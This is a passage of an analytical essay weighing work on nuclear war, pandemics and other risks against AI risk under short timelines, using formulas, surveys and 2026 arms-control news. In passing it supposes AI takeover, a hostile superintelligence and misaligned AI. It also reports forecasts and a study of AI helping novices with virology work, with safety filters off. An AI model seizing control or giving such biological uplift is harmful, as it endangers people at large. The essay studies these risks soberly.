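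The inputs justify that caution. The published estimate for pandemics was about $104,000 per life saved, and the post replaced it with one hundredth of that, partly because the same work would prevent smaller outbreaks. The AI figure assumes that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would remove a hundredth of the risk, so it is little help to someone who expects transformative AI in five years. The nuclear figure assumes a 40 percent chance of nuclear war within a century. Using 5 percent instead, as Shulman and Thornley do for full-scale war, raises the cost per life saved from $1,250 to $10,000, which makes malaria nets more cost-effective.

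Shulman and Thornley's package does even worse on this comparison. Dividing $400 billion by 5 million lives gives $80,000 per life, or $16,000 if the measures cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. The US government will pay $11.8 million to prevent one road death, so the package is excellent value by that standard, but it is poor value for a donor who could buy bed nets. The best measures in the package would cost less per life than the average. However, some readers of the comparison expected that donations beyond the billions already likely to go to existential risk would achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion did.

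One argument is that a moderate concern for the future is enough to put existential risk first, perhaps with all later generations together counting 10 to 100 times as much as the present one. Suppose they count ten times as much, the low end of that range, and that work on AI and on nuclear war each costs $10,000 per present life saved. Preventing extinction by AI is then worth eleven times as much, so its effective cost falls to about $900 per life, less than that of malaria nets. But if only one full-scale nuclear war in 50 would end humanity's prospects, the effective cost of the nuclear work falls only to about $7,600, which is still more than that of the nets.

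## A model of what work on other risks is worth when AI is near

People who care mainly about the long-term future can agree on the arguments and still reach opposite conclusions because they use different numbers. A short formula shows which numbers matter and how they combine. The inputs used here are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy rather than to estimate how dangerous the world is.

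Suppose a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could strike in any year, and its main long-term effect would be to make a good AI transition less likely. A foundation is considering a project that would slightly reduce the annual risk of such a catastrophe. The project's value depends on seven quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| f | Fraction of the hazard that the project removes | 1% |
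| h | Annual hazard of a catastrophe | 0.1% |
| T | Years until the AI transition | 40 or 10 |
| s | Chance that the hazard persists after AI arrives | 0 |
| M | Further years of exposure if it does persist | Irrelevant while s is 0 |
| d | Share of the chance of a good transition that a catastrophe would destroy | 0.1 |
| q | Chance that the transition goes well if no catastrophe happens | 0.8 |

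value ≈ f × h × (T + sM) × d × q

The project lowers the chance of a catastrophe by f × h each year. Multiplying this by the expected number of dangerous years, T + sM, gives the chance that the project prevents a catastrophe. A catastrophe would lower the chance of a good outcome by d × q, which in the example is 8 percentage points, from 80 percent to 72. Multiplying the chance of preventing a catastrophe by d × q gives the amount the project adds to the probability of a good long-term future.

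If AI is 40 years away, the project has a 1 in 2,500 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and its value is 0.000032. If AI is 10 years away, the value is 0.000008, a quarter as much. To be worth as much as the project, an AI project would have to raise q by about the same amount. Since q is 80 percent, the transition has a 20 percent chance of going badly. The last column shows how much of that risk the AI project would have to remove.

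| Case | Value of the project | q that AI work must reach | Share of AI risk that AI work must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in 40 years | 0.000032 | 80.0032% | 1 in 6,250 |
| AI in 10 years | 0.000008 | 80.0008% | 1 in 25,000 |
| AI in 10 years, hazard three times as high | 0.000024 | 80.0024% | 1 in 8,300 |
| AI in 10 years, 20% chance that the hazard lasts 50 years more | 0.000016 | 80.0016% | 1 in 12,500 |

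Short timelines therefore reduce the project's value, but other changes can offset much of the loss. If AI helps attackers and triples the hazard, the project returns to three-quarters of its original value. A one in five chance that the danger lasts another 50 years adds ten expected years to the first ten, which doubles the value.

The last column also shows that with AI ten years away, removing 1 in 25,000 of the AI risk does as much good as removing 1 in 100 of the other hazard. A funder should therefore prefer the other project only if the same money removes at least 250 times as large a fraction of its hazard. With AI 40 years away, the ratio is about 63. The fourfold cut in T matters most to a funder who thinks the true ratio is between 63 and 250.

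Greater pessimism about AI means a lower q, which reduces the project's value in proportion. Short timelines may also lower q by leaving less time to prepare. If AI were 10 years away instead of 40, and q fell from 80 percent to 60 percent as a result, the project's value would fall to 0.000006.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up each year's risk as if a catastrophe could happen more than once. This makes little difference when the hazard is small. An exact calculation for the 40-year case gives a value about 4 percent lower.

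More importantly, the formula assumes that a project starts work at once, which the hotline would not. It also assumes that the hazard is the same every year, although pandemic risk may be rising, and it uses a single number for T, although nobody knows when AI will arrive. For a project that starts at once, someone unsure about T should use the average number of years, which can be much higher than the most likely number.

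The term sM is a generous estimate because it assumes the project would keep working through every dangerous year after AI arrives. A nuclear hotline might be obsolete by then even if the missiles remained. If there is an even chance of that, s should be 0.1 instead of 0.2. The formula also uses the same d before and after AI arrives, although a civilization with advanced AI might recover from a catastrophe more easily. Before the transition, d could be negative if a catastrophe delayed AI and the survivors used the extra time well. The formula counts deaths only through their effect on the long-term future.

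In the example, h × d is 0.01 percent a year, or roughly 1 percent a century. Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear war at a tenth of that, and the risk from engineered pandemics at more than three times that. But the nuclear estimate may be too low for this purpose. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5 percent a century. If such a war reduced the chance of a good AI transition by a tenth, the expected loss would be 0.5 percent a century, five times Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war. The effect of a nuclear war on the AI transition could therefore matter more than the chance that the war ends civilization.

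### What one more year costs

The formula takes the date of AI as given. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) tries to estimate what would happen if AI came a year later. McAleese guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that alignment research would bring this close to zero over about 50 years. If progress is steady, each year of delay would remove one percentage point of AI risk.

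Each year of delay also adds a year of exposure to other existential risks. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese found that natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only 0.0001 percentage points of risk per year. Including nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics brings the total to 0.003 points, about 1/300 of the gain from delay.

McAleese left engineered pandemics out of that total, treating them as a transition risk from a new technology. Engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other risks caused by people together come to about 8 percent over the century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. McAleese concluded that delay could raise total risk if these dangers are larger than the risk from AI, or growing. But 8 percent spread evenly over a century is only 0.08 percentage points a year, a twelfth of the assumed gain from delay. Delay would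 raise total risk only if the dangers were concentrated in the extra years, or if alignment research were much less productive than McAleese assumed.

The one-point gain from delay is the least reliable number in the comparison. McAleese called it very uncertain, but thought an estimate within a factor of ten was good enough because the risks differ so much in size. That is reasonable for asteroids but less so for engineered pandemics, because if the estimate is ten times too high, the true gain is 0.1 points, about the same as the loss from delay.

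Four years later, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) also wrote that nobody knows how productive safety research is. Gan models a leading AI company and applies the distinction between state and transition risks to AI itself. Running today's models is a state risk, which lasts as long as they run, and training a stronger model is a transition risk, which arises each time. Going more slowly prolongs the state risk, and it reduces the transition risk only if the company uses the time for safety research. In one scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and 8 percent if the company concentrates on safety research before moving on, under a rule that allows at most a year of delay. In the illustrative model, a year's extra exposure to other risks adds about 0.01 percentage points of risk, which is trivial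 compared with the 67-point reduction in Gan's scenario.

None of this means that work on other risks is useless. McAleese recommended reducing all existential risks, partly because this would let humanity wait more safely if alignment needed more time. A simple rule shows how. If the only aim is to survive, it is worth waiting as long as the yearly proportional rise in the chance that AI goes well exceeds the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If AI risk shrinks at a steady rate, the best time to stop waiting is when

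remaining AI risk = extinction rate ÷ (extinction rate + rate at which AI risk shrinks)

With an extinction rate of 0.1 percent a year and AI risk shrinking by 10 percent a year, humanity should go ahead once the AI risk is down to about 1 percent. If work on other risks halved the extinction rate, humanity should wait about seven more years, until the AI risk was 0.5 percent.

The rule also shows why a frightened government might move too early. A government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, and cares only about its own survival, would accept an AI risk of about 9 percent. Making nuclear war less likely would give it less reason to take that risk. The illustrative formula leaves out this benefit because it treats T and q as fixed. The benefit exists only if someone can choose when to build superintelligence, so it is worth little if companies are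 racing and nobody can stop them.

### High risk and the "time of perils"

The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned whether a dangerous world makes it more important to reduce existential risk. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad begins with a model in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) ÷ r

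The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent a century, but almost a thousand if it is 0.1 percent.

Halving the risk for this century only is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. In the more dangerous world, the action is more likely to save humanity, but humanity will probably not last long afterwards, and the two effects cancel exactly. Removing a fixed amount of this century's risk, however, does less good in the more dangerous world. Removing one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20 percent, and half a century when it is 2 percent.

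The same reasoning applies to reducing one risk among several. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) reworked an estimate that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1 percent. One version of the original estimate gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If humanity faces a total extinction risk of 20 percent a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending also lowers biological risk only in this century, rather than in every later one too, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Under that same assumption, but with a total risk of 1 percent a century, the cost is $1,800 to $5,000.

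This conclusion need not hold if the danger is temporary. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad calculated the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 percent to 18 percent, under different versions of the hypothesis.

| How long the 20% risk lasts | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
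|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 centuries | 16 centuries | 160 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the risk never falls, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. So reducing risk now is enormously valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person should spend a lot on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

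Thorstad considered three reasons why the danger might end soon (greater wisdom, greater wealth and settling other planets) and found none convincing. Settling Mars would protect people from an asteroid, for example, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence. In a footnote, Thorstad set aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, because the question was too large for the paper.

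Many people with short timelines expect a transition within about ten years after which, if it goes well, existential risk will be very low. This is an extreme version of the time of perils hypothesis, and it affects work on other risks in two ways. It leaves fewer years in which the work can help, as the illustrative formula shows, but it also makes surviving those years far more valuable. Someone who expects a 20 percent risk every century forever values the future at four centuries. If they instead expect AI to cut the risk to 0.1 percent a century, they value the future after a good transition at nearly a thousand centuries, about 250 times as much. That change is far larger than a fourfold cut in the years of exposure.

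The belief that AI will soon end the danger can therefore make preventing nuclear war more valuable compared with distributing malaria nets, at least for someone who counts future generations fully. It does not make nuclear work more valuable compared with AI work, because a good transition leads to the same long future whichever project made it possible. The illustrative formula does not show the increase relative to malaria nets, because it measures everything as a share of that future.

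*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that even a small chance of the risk falling close to zero keeps risk reduction very valuable. On Thorstad's figures, a 10 percent chance of the best case in the table is worth 16 centuries. A critic could answer that such estimates come from multiplying a guess by a huge number. But the reply shows that Thorstad's argument requires confidence that the danger will continue, not just doubt about whether it will end.

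### The growth rate that minimises risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines the possibility that wealth ends the time of perils. In its model, annual existential risk depends on how advanced technology is. Faster progress means spending less time at each dangerous level of technology.

In their model, the hazard can fall because people choose to reduce it. New technology makes the world more dangerous, but it also makes people richer, and richer people are more willing to give up consumption for safety. Risk can then rise and later fall, as pollution has in some countries that industrialised and afterwards paid to clean up. In one simulation, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and rising, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year advance in technology skips a decade of danger and raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage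 points.

The result is less clear when the danger comes from developing new technologies (transition risk) rather than from living with them (state risk). If each invention carries a fixed risk, the speed of development doesn't affect the total risk, but if developing many at once is more dangerous than developing them one after another, speed can raise it. The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), transition risk can limit that rate, but the rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

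The model does not support the claim that slowing AI usually makes civilization less safe, although 2PM, a business publication, took the paper to mean this about technology in general. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the basic result applies only to a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. It does not cover bringing AI forward by ten years while alignment research, vaccines and treaties stay on their old schedule. The result about wealth also assumes that governments choose the best trade-off between safety and consumption. Thorstad had objected to this assumption in an earlier version, and to treating consumption as the cause of risk when the worst dangers come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model withstands the criticism, but accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion.

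McAleese's figures and those from the growth model seem to point in opposite directions because they are about different changes. McAleese estimates that delaying AI alone by ten years would reduce AI risk by ten percentage points, because researchers would use the time. In the growth model, skipping ten years of everything gains less than one point, and the model has no separate stock of alignment research that would grow during a delay. Both treat the years before a safe future as dangerous, and in both, going slowly does less harm if the hazard in those years is lower.

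### An estimate for three AI dates

In January 2026, two researchers at Forethought each estimated how likely the world is to avoid other catastrophes over roughly the next century, depending on when AI research is fully automated. They were thinking mainly of war and biological weapons. The estimates assume that AI does not take over and that no tiny group seizes control of the world.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | One researcher's estimate | The other's estimate |
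|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 97% | 98.5% |
| 2035 | 96% | 97% |
| 2045 | 95% | 95.5% |

Later AI gives more people time to acquire biological weapons and great powers more time to go to war, but it also leaves more time to build defences and negotiate treaties. Delay therefore raises the chance of a catastrophe only slightly. If AI arrives in 2045 rather than 2027, the chance rises from 3 to 5 percent on one estimate and from 1.5 to 4.5 percent on the other, an increase of 0.11 to 0.17 percentage points per year of delay.

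Fewer years of exposure cannot by themselves explain these numbers. Counting from January 2026, the wait is two years if AI arrives at the end of 2027 and 20 years if it arrives at the end of 2045. If the danger built up evenly during the wait and vanished when AI arrived, the risk in the early case would be a tenth of the risk in the late one, or about half a percentage point. Instead, it is 60 percent of the late risk on the first estimate and a third on the second. Most of the danger in the early case must therefore come during the transition or after it. In the illustrative formula, this means that either s is well above zero or the hazard is unusually high around the time AI arrives.

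Part of the explanation is that the researchers' catastrophes include pandemics designed with AI's help and wars between great powers over AI. Some of the danger therefore arrives with AI and continues afterward. A project would have to address those dangers to keep 60 percent of its value. A project to prevent accidental nuclear war in the next two years might keep much less.

By these estimates, preventing every one of these catastrophes would raise the expected value of the future by only about 1.5 to 5 percent. In the 2027 case, one researcher thought an extreme concentration of power was 8 times as likely as a catastrophe of this kind, and the other thought it was 13 times as likely. Preventing pandemics could still be a better use of a funder's money than preventing coups, but only if it were much cheaper. All of these figures warrant caution. One researcher called their own numbers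 "illegible guesses", and the other noted that this part of the estimate had little effect on the total.

### The quantities in dispute

Two people can disagree far more about the value of a project than about AI timelines. Suppose one puts the annual hazard at 0.05 percent, expects AI in five years, thinks a catastrophe would destroy a fiftieth of the chance of a good transition, and is sure that AI will end the danger. The other puts the hazard at 0.3 percent, expects AI in 15 years, thinks a catastrophe would destroy three-tenths of that chance, and sees a 30 percent chance that the danger will continue for 50 years after AI arrives. Both put q at 80 percent. Removing 1 percent of the hazard is worth 0.0000004 to the first person and 0.000216 to the second, which is 540 times as much. Their timelines account for a factor of three, the hazard for a factor of six, the damage to the transition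 for 15, and the years after AI for two.

Those numbers are invented, but people do disagree about the quantities they stand for. People who would shrink work on other risks usually expect a small T and an s close to zero. People who would keep it tend to think that the danger may outlast the transition, which means a higher s, or that a catastrophe would badly damage humanity's chances of handling AI well, which means a higher d. People who would redirect it think that AI is raising h in particular ways and that specialists can find projects with a large f that take effect before T runs out. Someone who gives little weight to the long-term future would count deaths and make little use of d or q.

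Even if the two people agreed on all of these, they would still have to settle how much of each danger a given sum of money can remove, because the formula starts from a project that removes 1 percent of a danger, regardless of cost. If that takes $10 million for one danger and $10 billion for another, the thousandfold difference in cost is larger than the combined effect of all their disagreements.

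## How much catastrophic risk falls before transformative AI arrives

If transformative AI is ten years away and a danger stays the same from year to year, about a tenth of the next century's risk falls before AI arrives. For climate change, the share would be much less than a tenth, because most of the harm comes later. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics may become more likely as AI advances, in which case an earlier AI transition would bring part of the danger forward rather than prevent it.

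### Natural hazards and climate change

The risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes is very small and constant over time. Spreading Ord's estimates evenly over the century gives a 1 in 10 million chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next ten years, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that a supervolcano does. AI progress does not make either more likely. Someone who had expected AI in a hundred years and now expects it in ten should value work on these hazards nine-tenths less, provided that AI ends the danger. Smaller eruptions, such as Tambora's in 1815, which ruined harvests in Europe and North America the following year, are more frequent but kill far fewer people.

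Cutting carbon dioxide emissions loses more than nine-tenths of its value. The gas stays in the air for centuries, and even steep cuts take about 20 years to clearly affect global temperatures. The extreme warming that worried Ord most would come late this century or afterward. Cutting methane emissions works faster because methane breaks down in about a decade.

Some climate shocks could still come soon. Drought and heat might ruin harvests in several major farming regions in the same year, possibly as early as next summer. Emissions cuts made today would do almost nothing to prevent this, but food reserves and plans for sharing grain would help immediately.

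### The annual risk of nuclear war

Countries have used nuclear weapons in war in only one year, 1945, so estimates of the annual hazard rest heavily on judgement. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. In it, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, estimated how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert answered 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. The median in a sample of the US public was 10 percent, or about 0.5 percent a year. The effective altruist's calculation of how short timelines affect nuclear work uses the same annual hazard.

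Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys. The table converts the median answers into yearly and ten-year risks, assuming a constant hazard.

| Who answered, and when | Event | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack | 2.2% | 20% |
| Nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 0.68% | 6.6% |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 2.5% |
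| Superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Nuclear experts, 2022 | Death of at least a tenth of humanity | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Death of at least a tenth of humanity | 0.06% | 0.6% |

Much of the spread arises because the estimates cover different events. A single weapon used against a military base would count in the first row but not in the last four. No nuclear attack happened in the ten years after the 2005 survey, but this is only mild evidence that its experts were too pessimistic, because an event with a 20 percent chance would not happen four times out of five.

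The choice of event explains only some of the differences between the estimates. The 2022 superforecasters gave a slightly higher yearly chance of a war killing a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, than the 2024 superforecasters gave of a war killing 10 million. Any war that killed 800 million people would also pass the 10 million threshold, so the two panels cannot both be right, and small differences between rows mean little.

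The 2022 survey is the most useful for estimating when a catastrophe might happen, because it covered three dates. The median expert gave a 1 percent chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2030, 3.4 percent by 2050 and 8 percent by 2100, so the risk is nearly the same every year. About six-sevenths of the risk they saw before 2100 therefore lay more than ten years after the survey. But only 12 nuclear experts took part, and they answered before the release of ChatGPT.

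The 2024 survey gives some reason to expect more danger in the next few years. The median expert saw a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, which would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert also saw a 25 percent chance that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by then, which would raise the risk by half. A violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but the median expert gave that only a 5 percent chance.

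The experts also considered a secure network linking the leaders of every nuclear-armed state, similar to the arms-control specialist's hotline. The median expert thought the network would cut the risk by a quarter, but saw only a 15 percent chance that governments would set it up, or 25 percent if somebody spent $500 million promoting it.

### Arms control in 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's main limits while the two countries worked out a replacement. The United States wanted a new agreement that included China, but has not begun negotiations with either country.

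The world's stock of nuclear warheads will probably start to grow again. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counted 12,187 warheads in January 2026, more than 2,100 of them on high alert. The total has fallen since the Cold War because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads faster than countries deployed new ones, but dismantling is now slowing and deployment is speeding up. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country, though even if it had 1,000 by 2030, its stockpile would be only about a quarter the size of Russia's or the United States'. France has also ordered an increase in its arsenal.

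Diplomacy to limit the spread of nuclear weapons has stalled too. In May 2026 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the failure to a deadlock over Iran.

The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they set out no steps toward limiting their arsenals. Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first, which was a hopeful sign. The Association's Daryl Kimball was unimpressed, noting that these countries, with Britain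 and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. The experts in the 2024 survey would probably agree, since a summit between rivals did not change their median forecast.

None of this proves that the annual hazard has risen. A country with twice as many warheads is not necessarily twice as likely to use them. When India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases in May 2025, some of which probably had nuclear roles, both countries took care to avoid escalation. But most of the forecasts in the table date from when New START was still in force, so they may be somewhat too low for the next ten years.

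### Whether nuclear war could cause extinction

Most published estimates of the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years fall between 0.005 and 1 percent, including Ord's estimate of 0.1 percent.

The critic with the far lower estimate multiplied three probabilities: a 1.3 percent chance each year that a country uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.2 percent chance that the war then grows so large that the world cannot produce enough food, and a one in a million chance that such a food shortage leads to extinction. The product is about 1 in 2 billion a year, and the critic lowered it much further after considering how few people past wars had killed.

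The third number is the weakest. The critic based it on the lifespan of a typical mammal species, about a million years. That gives the chance of extinction in an ordinary year, and there is no clear reason why it should be the same in a year when harvests have failed worldwide. A scientist who has modelled the climate after a nuclear war guessed that a very large one would carry an extinction risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Even the higher figure gives an annual risk of only about 1 in 18 million, compared with the 1 in 100,000 implied by Ord's estimate, though Ord also counts permanent collapses that leave survivors.

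Scientists disagree about the food shortage as well. Burning cities could send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the ground, an effect known as nuclear winter. The critic used results from two research groups whose implied amounts of soot for the same explosive power differ nearly seventyfold. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided after a study ordered by the US Congress, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). That study found the largest uncertainties near the start of the causal chain, in how much would burn and how much smoke would rise, and near its end, in how ecosystems and people would respond, and errors at each stage carry over into the next.

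At the severe end, Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* describes models in which the planet cools more than it did in the last ice age. Fish stocks would suffer along with crops, so fishing could not make up for the lost harvests. International trade would also break down. New Zealand, for example, might have enough land and sunlight to feed itself, but it imports all its refined fuel, and without diesel its farmers could not harvest as much food or get it to the cities. A United Nations panel is studying these effects and will report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

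The argument that humanity would survive is that the damage would be uneven. The critic cites a model in which Australia's crops and fisheries yield about a quarter more food than usual in the second year after the largest war, and a species can recover from a small number of survivors. This makes extinction very unlikely, but Ord was considering existing arsenals when he judged that no known pathway leads to it, and those arsenals are about to grow. Most longtermists care more about how a war that people survived would affect the AI transition.

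### How fast AI progress could cause a war

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that the risk of all-out war will not be constant. He expects it to rise as the world approaches and passes through an AI takeoff, a period in which AI automates scientific research, and military and other technologies advance much faster than before. If the risk were constant, work on preventing nuclear war would become less valuable as transformative AI came nearer.

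The argument builds on work by the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational governments ever fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful bargain should always leave both better off. Fearon answered that governments sometimes cannot reach that bargain or cannot trust it.

A commitment problem can prevent a bargain even when both sides prefer it to war. Suppose two equally strong countries divide 100 units of wealth and territory, and each would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever won. Each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 units from war, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than 40. Then one country learns that its rival will soon have AI-designed weapons with which it could take everything. The rival offers it 45 units permanently. That is better than war, but nothing will stop the rival from breaking its promise once it has the weapons. The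 first country may therefore attack now, because it can expect 40 units from war and could be left with none if it waits.

Nuclear weapons make this much less likely by making war more destructive. If each country lost 45 units by fighting, attacking now would be worth only 5, and the weaker country would attack only if it expected to end up with less than 5 by waiting. It would expect that if its rival were about to gain control of the whole world, or to acquire the means to destroy its nuclear forces before it could retaliate, but not if the rival were merely growing richer.

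Private information is another obstacle to a bargain. A government cannot prove that it has a secret military breakthrough without helping its rivals respond, and it may bluff if it has none. Faster research gives each side more secrets and makes them more valuable. A government might therefore start a war because it overestimates its own lead or fears a lead that its rival does not have.

Governments might also misjudge their position and hold out for a better deal than they could get. During a takeoff, leaders would have to make decisions under great stress about weapons that did not exist a year earlier, without similar cases to learn from. Cotton-Barratt adds that dictators may come to expect that AI will let them rule without other people's support, and may then worry less about how unpopular a nuclear war would be.

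Uncertainty about whether AI will make war more or less likely can itself raise the expected risk. Cotton-Barratt supposes that AI is as likely to multiply the annual risk by ten as to divide it by ten. The average is then (10 + 0.1) ÷ 2, or about five times the present risk. If the present risk is 0.25 percent a year, the median expert's estimate, the expected risk would rise to about 1.3 percent.

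AI might eventually make peace easier to keep, for example by carrying out arms inspections that both sides trust or finding compromises that human negotiators would miss. But Cotton-Barratt expects the dangers to arrive before such tools are good enough and governments trust them. The risk would then be highest around the transition, whenever that is. This makes this part of nuclear risk a transition risk, unlike the risk of a false alarm in an ordinary year, which is a state risk.

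Suppose the ordinary risk of nuclear war is 0.25 percent a year and the AI transition adds 2.5 percentage points, whenever it happens. The total risk is about 12.5 percent if transformative AI is 40 years away and 5 percent if it is ten years away, so the earlier date reduces the risk by 60 percent. Without the added transition risk, the reduction would be 75 percent. If the transition added 20 points, the reduction would be only 25 percent. A project that reduced only the transition risk would keep all its value with the earlier date, provided it was ready in time.

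Cotton-Barratt describes how a war might start but does not estimate how likely one is. He is unsure whether war, misaligned AI or permanent totalitarian rule is the largest danger of a takeoff. A lasting slowdown in AI would help, but a temporary pause could make matters worse, because progress might be even more sudden when it ended, or because some countries might keep developing AI in secret.

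### Why deterrence may hold

The commitment problem is most dangerous if AI can take away a country's ability to retaliate. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubted that it could, partly because submarines are hard to find. They thought one of the more plausible methods was a cyberattack on the networks connecting leaders to their weapons. Such an attack might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy more of the missiles. But some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders or networks. British submarines carry a letter with the prime minister's instructions in case the government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for ordering a retaliatory strike.

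A very fast takeoff is the harder case for them. They think the outcome depends on whether AI gives one country new military abilities faster than its rivals can adapt, which could leave the rivals vulnerable for a while. But testing an invention, building it in quantity and training an army to use it take much longer than inventing it. The United States also set a precedent for restraint when it had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did and did not attack to prevent a Soviet bomb.

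If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, a country that falls behind in AI can rely on its nuclear weapons to protect what it values most, and does not need to strike first. That largely solves the commitment problem, as long as the country's government believes it, but the problems of secrecy and misjudgement remain. Winter-Levy points out that rivals might not notice if the United States began using AI to process intelligence, so they could not be sure that their mobile missiles were still hidden. Such doubts could push a government into risky precautions and make an accidental war more likely.

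The survey by Williams and colleagues gives the reply some support. Submarines becoming easier to detect was another event that did not change the median respondent's forecast. But the question covered only that development, not a general upheaval in military technology.

### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

The risk of natural pandemics is fairly steady, and AI does little to increase it. Human-caused epidemics, whether accidental or deliberate, could become more likely as AI makes biological knowledge easier to use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, first under current conditions and then under various assumptions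 about AI.

The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Over ten years, those annual risks compound to 3 percent and 14 percent. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

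The experts thought safeguards could prevent most of the increase. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent a year. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against misuse and kept them closed, and if the law required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. Governments could adopt such rules within a few years, so much of the benefit could come before an early AI transition.

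*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar figures with a model of attacks by people acting alone. In its estimate, AI might raise the annual chance that such an attack causes an epidemic from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the rise in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, far fewer than Covid caused.

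The figures for epidemics and nuclear war are both around 0.3 percent a year, but they use different death thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey covers epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, while the survey by Williams and colleagues covers nuclear catastrophes that kill at least 10 million. Few of these epidemics would threaten civilization, and nobody has good evidence of how few. Forecasters also disagree about how the risks rank. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both the experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought biological risks were less likely than nuclear war or AI to cause a catastrophe or extinction. Ord, by contrast, thought an engineered pandemic was about 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

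### A laboratory test of AI assistance

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, everyone had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt, without being taught how, five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus.

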